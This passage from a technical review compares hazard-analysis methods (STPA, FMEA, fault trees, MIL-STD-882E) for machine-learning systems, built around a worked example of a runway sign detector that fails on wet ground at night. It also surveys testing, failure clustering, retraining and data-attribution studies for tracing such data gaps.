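Both lists have 47 entries, but the counts are a poor measure of quality because neither list was meant to be complete. Both methods found that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The resulting gap in the data could leave the model unable to draw what those words describe. Only STPA found that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. It also showed that the product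 team never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images.

An FMEA of the workflow could have included a late handover if the analyst had listed the handover as a step. The same lead author carried out both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. The comparison suggests that STPA draws attention to relations between teams, but it is weak evidence that FMEA would miss them.

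### A hazard behind a low rating

A team can also miss a hazard by deciding too early which components to analyse. In February 2026, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues argued against assuming that an AI component is harmless because it has a "quality management" rating under ISO 26262. Their example was a hands-off driving feature that switches on outside its operational design domain.

ISO 26262 rates hazards by combining severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can avoid harm). This hazard scored 2 on each, where 3 is the worst for severity and controllability and 4 is the highest for exposure. One more point on any of them would have put it in the lowest of the four safety levels that carry special requirements. The rating is therefore sensitive to the assumption that a driver can normally take over, and a driver who has just accepted an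 offer to let go of the wheel may be slower to do so. Under the ISO 21448 test, which does not consider exposure, this hazard needed further assessment.

They recommend STPA because it covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, and they suggest using either STPA or fault tree analysis to derive requirements. In one example requirement, the software must calculate its confidence that the car is inside its domain at least five times a second. If that confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. However, their worked example uses standard risk ratings and a cause tree, so it supports analysing low-rated components but does not test STPA.

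An STPA of the feature would also treat the driver as a controller. The offer to take over steering implies that the road is suitable, so a wrong offer gives the driver an incorrect process model too. The driver, who is supposed to catch the software's mistake, then relies on the same wrong information.

### Ranking hazards and limiting the scope

STPA can produce a long list of scenarios. Ten control actions, four types of unsafe action and five contexts give 200 combinations, and three loss scenarios for each would make 600. *RL-STPA* describes STPA as a worst-case method, and STPA has no equivalent of the RPN or of a fault tree's probabilities. In the blackout example, analysts could derive the requirement that assistants answer before a waiting car blocks traffic. They would need a calculation like the one for the queue to find out how many assistants that takes.

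Under MIL-STD-882E, the system-level standard that Khlaaf prefers to hardware techniques, assessors rank hazards by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and by frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers in people with darker skin because its training data underrepresents them. This hazard receives a rating of 2B (critical and probable). Assessors rate the hazard again after each set of remedies, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

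To keep the list of hazards manageable, Khlaaf first defines an operational design domain for the AI system, which covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these for one application at a time. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. This partly answers the practitioners' question about general-purpose models, although a developer whose model has thousands of uses would need many assessments.

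The ranking still depends on estimated frequency, and Khlaaf acknowledges that determining failure probabilities for AI systems is an open problem. Khlaaf also regards STPA as a necessary addition for analysing emergent behaviour, so a team could use STPA to find hazards and the MIL-STD-882E matrix to rank them.

A ranking and a defined domain don't help if the control diagram leaves out the part of the system where the hazard arises. An analyst who drew only the car, its sensors and the road would not have found the queue of requests in San Francisco. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, assumptions and expertise, and suggest that several different analysts work separately and compare their lists. This adds work to a method that already takes considerable time.

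## One data gap traced in both directions

Suppose the training set for Pai's sign detector contains no pictures of No Entry signs at night on wet ground. Wet tarmac reflects the sign and the lights around it, so the camera picks up glare and sometimes a second, upside-down sign. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, and a reflection may break that assumption. An inductive analysis can reach this gap from the way the team collected its data, and a deductive analysis can reach it from a missing alert. (The figures for this example are illustrative.)

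### Upward from the missing pictures

In a process FMEA, the analyst applies the guide word "no" to the list of requested conditions and notices that wet ground at night is missing. The team might have asked for night pictures and rain pictures separately, and the camera crews delivered pictures of dry nights and rainy days. A coverage check would find no pictures of wet ground at night, provided that the tags record the state of the ground. Pai would trace the gap further back, to the definition of the operational design domain, because Pai attributes failures on unusual inputs to an inadequate definition.

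Next, the network may perform poorly in this condition. It was trained on signs at night and signs on wet ground, so it might handle the two conditions together, or the reflections might make it fail. The analyst cannot settle this by reasoning, for the same reason that Delseny and colleagues found such traces intractable.

After that link, the trace is easy again. If the network misses the sign in at least seven of twelve images, no alert sounds, and the pilot has to notice the sign unaided. How serious this is depends on how the aircraft uses the network's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) assigns the lowest assurance level to a version that only supports a pilot who stays in full control, but one of the two highest to a version that helps an aircraft taxi autonomously.

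The FMEA row therefore has a cause and a possible severity, but its effect is unknown until someone tests the network. Many other rows will look the same, such as those for snow, low sun, faded paint and new types of lamp. The team can decide which to test first by estimating how often aircraft meet each condition, but it can't yet rank them by how badly the network performs.

### Downward from a missing alert

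A fault tree built before the system enters service stops at the basic event "network misses the sign". The analyst needs an actual failure to trace the cause further, but a missing alert is easy to overlook because the pilot usually sees the sign and stops anyway. Suppose the team compares recordings of 1,000 approaches with a map of the airports' signs and finds 13 approaches with no alert.

The recordings show that the camera, the controller and the cockpit warning all worked, so the network must have missed the sign in too many images each time. If it missed 10% of images independently, it would miss that many in about one in 20,000 approaches. It did so in 13 of 1,000, so something caused the misses to occur together.

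All 13 cases happened at night on wet ground, but 11 of them also happened at one airport, which has older signs. The team checks the training set and finds no pictures of wet ground at night and none of the older signs. A search like this nearly always finds something missing, because no dataset contains every combination of airport, sign, weather and camera angle. A condition's absence from the training set makes it a possible cause of the failures but doesn't show that it caused them.

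*FailureAtlas* (2025) automates this kind of count for text-to-image models. It finds groups of prompts that the model gets wrong, then counts how often their objects and attributes occur together in the training set. If the count falls below a set fraction of the average for comparable groups, it attributes the error to data scarcity. It warns that adding data may not fully fix the failure.

| | Upward from the data | Downward from the missing alert |
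|---|---|---|
| What the analyst needs to know first | Which conditions the dataset should cover | That a missing alert is dangerous and, to find a specific cause, at least one recorded case |
| Where the trace stalls | At whether the missing pictures make the network miss signs | At which of several shared conditions made the network miss the signs |
| What it would overlook | Conditions that nobody listed, and causes outside the data process, such as a dirty lens | Gaps that have not yet caused a recorded failure, and harms other than the chosen top event, such as false alerts |
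| What the team can do before further tests | Collect the missing pictures or exclude wet nights from the operating domain | Warn crews and restrict use in the suspected conditions |

Neither trace establishes how the contents of the dataset relate to the errors of the network. The analyst working upward has found a gap but doesn't know whether it causes errors, while the one working downward doesn't know which gap explains the errors they have found. Three kinds of test can help, and they differ in how close they come to establishing a cause.

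### Error rates on subsets

The easiest test is to measure the miss rate for each condition. Suppose the team collects new test pictures and gets these results, with each condition's share of approaches in brackets.

| | Dry ground | Wet ground |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8% missed (72%) | 9% missed (18%) |
| Night | 10% missed (8%) | 60% missed (2%) |

The overall miss rate is 9.4%, which meets Pai's limit of 10%. Tagging only the time of day would have shown a miss rate of 20% at night, and tagging only the ground would have shown 14% on wet surfaces. Either rate alone would have looked like a mild problem. The team has to combine the two tags to see how weak the network is on wet surfaces at night.

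A few wet-night approaches are enough to reveal a weakness this severe. At a 60% miss rate, the system fails to confirm about two signs in three (treating misses within wet nights as independent), so the chance that five wet-night approaches would all produce an alert is 0.4%. Showing that the system is good enough takes far more data. If the team allots half of the permitted missing alerts to wet nights, the system can miss at most one alert in 200 on those nights. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take about 600 wet-night approaches without a missing alert.

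The team first needs suitable test pictures, and a test set collected under the same request as the training set will have the same gap. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) proposes filling such gaps with generated pictures. One example uses trail cameras, which record most night pictures in grey infrared. To imitate an underrepresented condition, the researchers kept 864 daytime pictures but only 100 of the 298 night ones. For an error rate near 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way with 100 pictures and about two with 864. Generated pictures can narrow that margin, but the team would have to show that the airport network reacts to generated reflections as it does to real ones.

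Testing many subsets also produces false leads. If a team checks 120 combinations and each check has a 5% chance of flagging a sound one, about six will look weak by chance, so flagged combinations need a second test on new pictures. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues that the subsets should follow the operational design domain. Safety engineers can then understand a weakness such as "wet ground at night", and developers know which data to collect.

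In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) measured how the same trained detector responds to pictures of people degraded in 17 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects. For 15 of the 17, the detector's behaviour moved further from normal as the degradation became more severe. The differences between conditions were about 14 times as large as the differences between separate sets of pictures in the same condition, so they were not sampling noise.

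They found that degradations from the same family, such as two kinds of blur, were barely more likely to affect the detector alike than degradations from different families, so an analyst who sees only the pattern of errors has little chance of working out the condition behind it. The best confidence threshold also varied, from about 0.27 for normal pictures to about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. A network might still give a sign on wet ground a higher score than its surroundings, but not high enough to count as a detection. Lowering the threshold on wet nights would then recover some of the missed signs without new training data, although it could also increase false detections.

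Becker and colleagues changed the test pictures but not the training data. Such an experiment can show that wet ground at night triggers the misses, but not that they happen *because* the training set lacked such pictures. Glare could also hide the sign from a network trained on thousands of pictures of wet ground at night.

### Grouping the failures

Subset tests work only for conditions that someone has tagged. Without tags, a team can use a program to group failures by appearance, then look for what each group has in common. *CAFD* (2026) describes a procedure by Aghababaeyan and colleagues in which a second, ready-made network converts each failing picture into a long list of numbers describing its visual features. The program compresses these lists, then looks for dense clusters of similar pictures. In their experiments, failures tended to share a root cause with others in their cluster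 but not with those in other clusters.

For the airport system, the result of clustering depends on which failures the team includes. Wet nights account for nearly all the missing alerts but only 13% of the missed images, because dry days are much more common. The team should therefore cluster the approaches that ended without an alert and compare each cluster with the successes. For example, a yellow sign in half the failures is not informative if half of all approaches show one.

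A cluster can be too broad to act on. A group labelled "dark pictures" might mix wet ground with signs whose lamps have failed, which need different remedies. *CB-SLICE* (2026) prioritizes small, uniform groups for this reason. In its example, men with blond hair are an underrepresented group that may contain subgroups, such as young men and men with rosy cheeks.

*GH-ESD* (2025) identified "bicycle partially occluded by a person" as a condition in which an object detector fails, then searched the training set for matching pictures and gave them more weight in further training. This remedy works when the training set has some examples of a condition but too few. It can't help with wet nights, because the training set has no pictures of them.

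Another approach is to locate the error inside the network. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), Hu, Gopinath and colleagues divided an image classifier into an encoder, which extracts features from the picture, and a head, which turns those features into a label. They translated the encoder's output into the format of a second model trained on pictures with captions. If the second model could name the object from the translated features, they attributed the mistake to the head. If it could not, they attributed the mistake to the encoder. About 40% of the misclassifications came from the encoder and 60% from the head.

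Hu and colleagues also compared failures with successes using human-readable concepts. For instance, a picture of a lorry should score higher for "metallic" than for "ears". If this holds much less often for misclassified lorries than for correctly classified ones, that suggests the network handles a concept badly. The method depends on the second model recognising the object. They suggest using the concepts to choose pictures for retraining but leave the retraining to future work, so they have not shown that a lack of such pictures caused the errors.

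### Retraining with one thing changed

The direct test of a data cause is to train the network with and without the suspected data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines the ideal version for a set S of training examples:

effect of S = loss of the model trained without S − loss of the model trained with S,

where both models go through the same training procedure and the loss is measured on the test case of interest. *GUDA* (2026) applies the same idea to whole groups of training data for image generators, by asking how the model would behave if one group had been absent.

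There are no wet-night pictures to remove, so the team has to add some. Adding 1,000 also makes the training set larger, so any improvement could come from its size. A fair comparison needs a third version trained with 1,000 extra pictures of ordinary conditions, with the same network design and training settings for all three versions.

| Training set | Misses on wet nights |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
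| Original plus 1,000 dry-ground pictures | 57% |
| Original plus 1,000 wet-night pictures | 14% |

Here the wet-night content accounts for 43 percentage points, not 46. Each version again needs several runs, because if results vary by three points from run to run, the difference between the first two rows is indistinguishable from noise. If the last row had been 55%, the missing pictures would not have been the main cause. The camera might instead have been unable to make out the sign through the glare, and the team would then need a better camera or have to exclude wet nights.

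The same experiment can separate the effect of wet ground from that of the older signs. The team would take all the new pictures at airports with modern signs, then test the network at the airport with older signs. If the misses disappear there too, the older signs probably didn't cause them.

An analyst working upward can run a version of this test before collecting any new training pictures. The team removes a condition that the dataset contains, such as wet ground by day, retrains the network and measures how much worse it performs on wet days. A large drop would suggest that the network copes badly with conditions it has not seen, which would move the wet-night row up the list, although it would not prove that wet nights are a problem.

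The closest published experiment to the wet-night case is *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, from 2025. It used an image-editing model to turn simulated driving pictures into 4,270 usable pictures of fog, 4,484 of rain and 4,780 of night, then trained detectors with and without them. For one detector, the gap in vehicle detection scores between default conditions and fog shrank from about 0.3 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that extra foggy pictures can repair a weakness in fog, but weaker evidence about the cause, because adding thousands of pictures changes both the size and the content of the training set.

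Experiments on language models have tested data removal more strictly, because researchers can plant the cause themselves. *DATE-LM* (2025) put false facts into the training text, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. The researchers used several methods to rank the training examples by their likely influence, removed the ten highest-ranked for each subject and retrained the models. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often, and the methods designed to trace influence outperformed simpler baselines.

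Such rankings are useful because retraining a model for every suspect example would take too much computation, but they can mislead. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that many of them score each example separately and add up the scores, which ignores interactions between examples. If a training set had 1,000 near-identical wet-night pictures, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, but removing them all could ruin the network's performance.

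The result also depends on which behaviour the ranking is meant to explain. In one comparison in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), examples the researchers had planted made up about 11% of the top of a random ranking. One method raised that share to 15% when it was used to explain the model's whole response, and to 34% when it was used to explain the margin between the right and wrong answers. The researchers also checked rankings by removing the top 500 examples and retraining with the same random seed and settings. For the airport, the behaviour to trace would be the missed signs on wet nights, not the network's average error.

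After these tests, the team still has to choose where to make the correction. Skoglund and colleagues say the choice depends on the root cause. If the requirement omitted wet nights, adding pictures of them repairs this network, but the next dataset built to the same requirement will have the same gap.

### Which explanations can supply a chain of causes

Retraining is expensive, so it would help if a tool could identify the cause from the network's behaviour. In June 2026, Priyadershi and colleagues examined which kinds of explanation could supply the directed chain of causes that ISO/PAS 8800 describes. They used four safety publications to draw up 19 criteria covering seven stages of a system's life, then scored six types of explanation against them. A method got two points for each criterion that its type of output could fully satisfy, one for each it could partly satisfy, and none for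 the rest.

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is eight points. A structural causal model, a graph of causes and effects with equations attached, scored eight, while the best method without a causal model scored three. Causal methods also scored clearly higher in data management and incident investigation, the two stages closest to the wet-night problem. Even an accurate SHAP ranking of features doesn't show what causes what.

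The researchers assigned these scores themselves, rating what each type of output could contain. They also read the standards' term "causal" in Judea Pearl's strict sense, which favours causal models, and they acknowledge that other readings would produce more neutral criteria.

Their test on 1,996 altered driving clips shows that a method can deliver much less than its output type allows. They looked at silent failures, in which the model's planned path ended more than a metre from where it should have but its written reasoning did not change. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. The causal graph fitted to the data linked only three of the seven kinds of disturbance to the change in path: brightness, darkness and random noise. A looser statistical threshold added fog, but motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor never appeared.

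Those three did affect the driving. The statistical test missed them partly because each was absent from at least 92% of the rows in the data. Wet nights, at 2% of approaches, would be rarer still, so an engineer who treated a missing arrow as proof of no effect could wrongly rule them out.

A much simpler comparison, between the clean and disturbed versions of the same clips, showed an effect for all seven. This arguably measures cause and effect directly, though the paper counts it as correlational evidence. The researchers applied each disturbance themselves and left the rest of the clip unchanged. The comparison doesn't show the steps between cause and effect, but it is more reliable than a graph inferred from the same data. For the airport team, this favours controlled tests over explanation tools, which are better suited to suggesting what to test.

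### Using both directions on one system

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* combines an FMEA and a fault tree for a hospital process in which a scanner produces an image, a trained model marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The FMEA comes first and deliberately excludes any checks already in place. It gives these scores for a faulty prediction.

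| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The fault tree starts from "wrong treatment" and works down. A faulty prediction leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so an AND gate joins the two events. On a second pass through the FMEA, the team can therefore lower the detection score for the model that is not robust. The paper describes its scores as illustrative and does not give the new score.

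How far the score should fall depends on how many errors the physicians catch. If each step on the paper's detection scale changes the chance of missing an error by the same factor, physicians who miss 5% of the model's errors justify a score of about 8, which lowers the RPN only from 240 to 192. For a score of 3, they could miss no more than about one error in 1,800. The AND gate shows that a check exists, but the team needs data on the physicians' performance to set the score. The paper also advises against relying on this check alone and suggests that hospitals regularly test the model on their own images, including corrupted ones.

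The airport system has a similar AND gate, because an aircraft enters the restricted area only if the alert is missing and the pilot overlooks the sign. But wet nights make the sign harder to see for both the model and the pilot. Suppose pilots overlook one sign in 1,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 100 on wet nights. Multiplying the average probabilities of a missing alert and an overlooked sign gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Calculating wet nights separately gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as much. Before lowering a detection score because of an AND gate, a team should check whether the conditions that cause the model to fail also make the person checking it more likely to fail.

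### Comparing the methods

In November 2025, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues compared four methods for analysing the safety of driving datasets.

| Method | Stage of the dataset | Strengths | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Requirements, design | Broad, systematic search for hazards | Laborious; qualitative |
| FTA | Design, implementation | Clear logic; can quantify risk | Needs a hazard defined in advance; becomes complex |
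| FMEA and process FMEA | Design, implementation | Detailed; sets priorities | Can be exhaustive; may miss interactions |
| STPA | Requirements, design | Finds hazards that arise from interactions | Needs expertise; produces many scenarios |

They recommend using all four, with HAZOP and STPA early to find hazards and the other two for structured checks. The table records their judgement, not experimental results, and its second column is only a rough guide. For example, the wet-night gap began in the requirements, where the table lists only HAZOP and STPA, but a process FMEA can also find it if it starts with the request for data, as Torc's does.

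Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared three analysis methods on ordinary software in a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven each analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method for each system, and together the groups applied every method to every system. The table gives the average results.

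| | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety requirements | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of requirement types | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The paper calls the first row "recall", but the three figures add up to exactly 1, so they appear to show how much each method contributed to the combined output, not what share of all the real requirements it found. STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10% when measured in requirements per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more with extra time.

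Fault tree analysis was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it traces the causes of one chosen event, while the students were trying to find as many requirements as possible. Each method had only three group reports, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. None of the three systems learned from data, so the experiment did not test how well the methods find a data gap like the missing wet nights.
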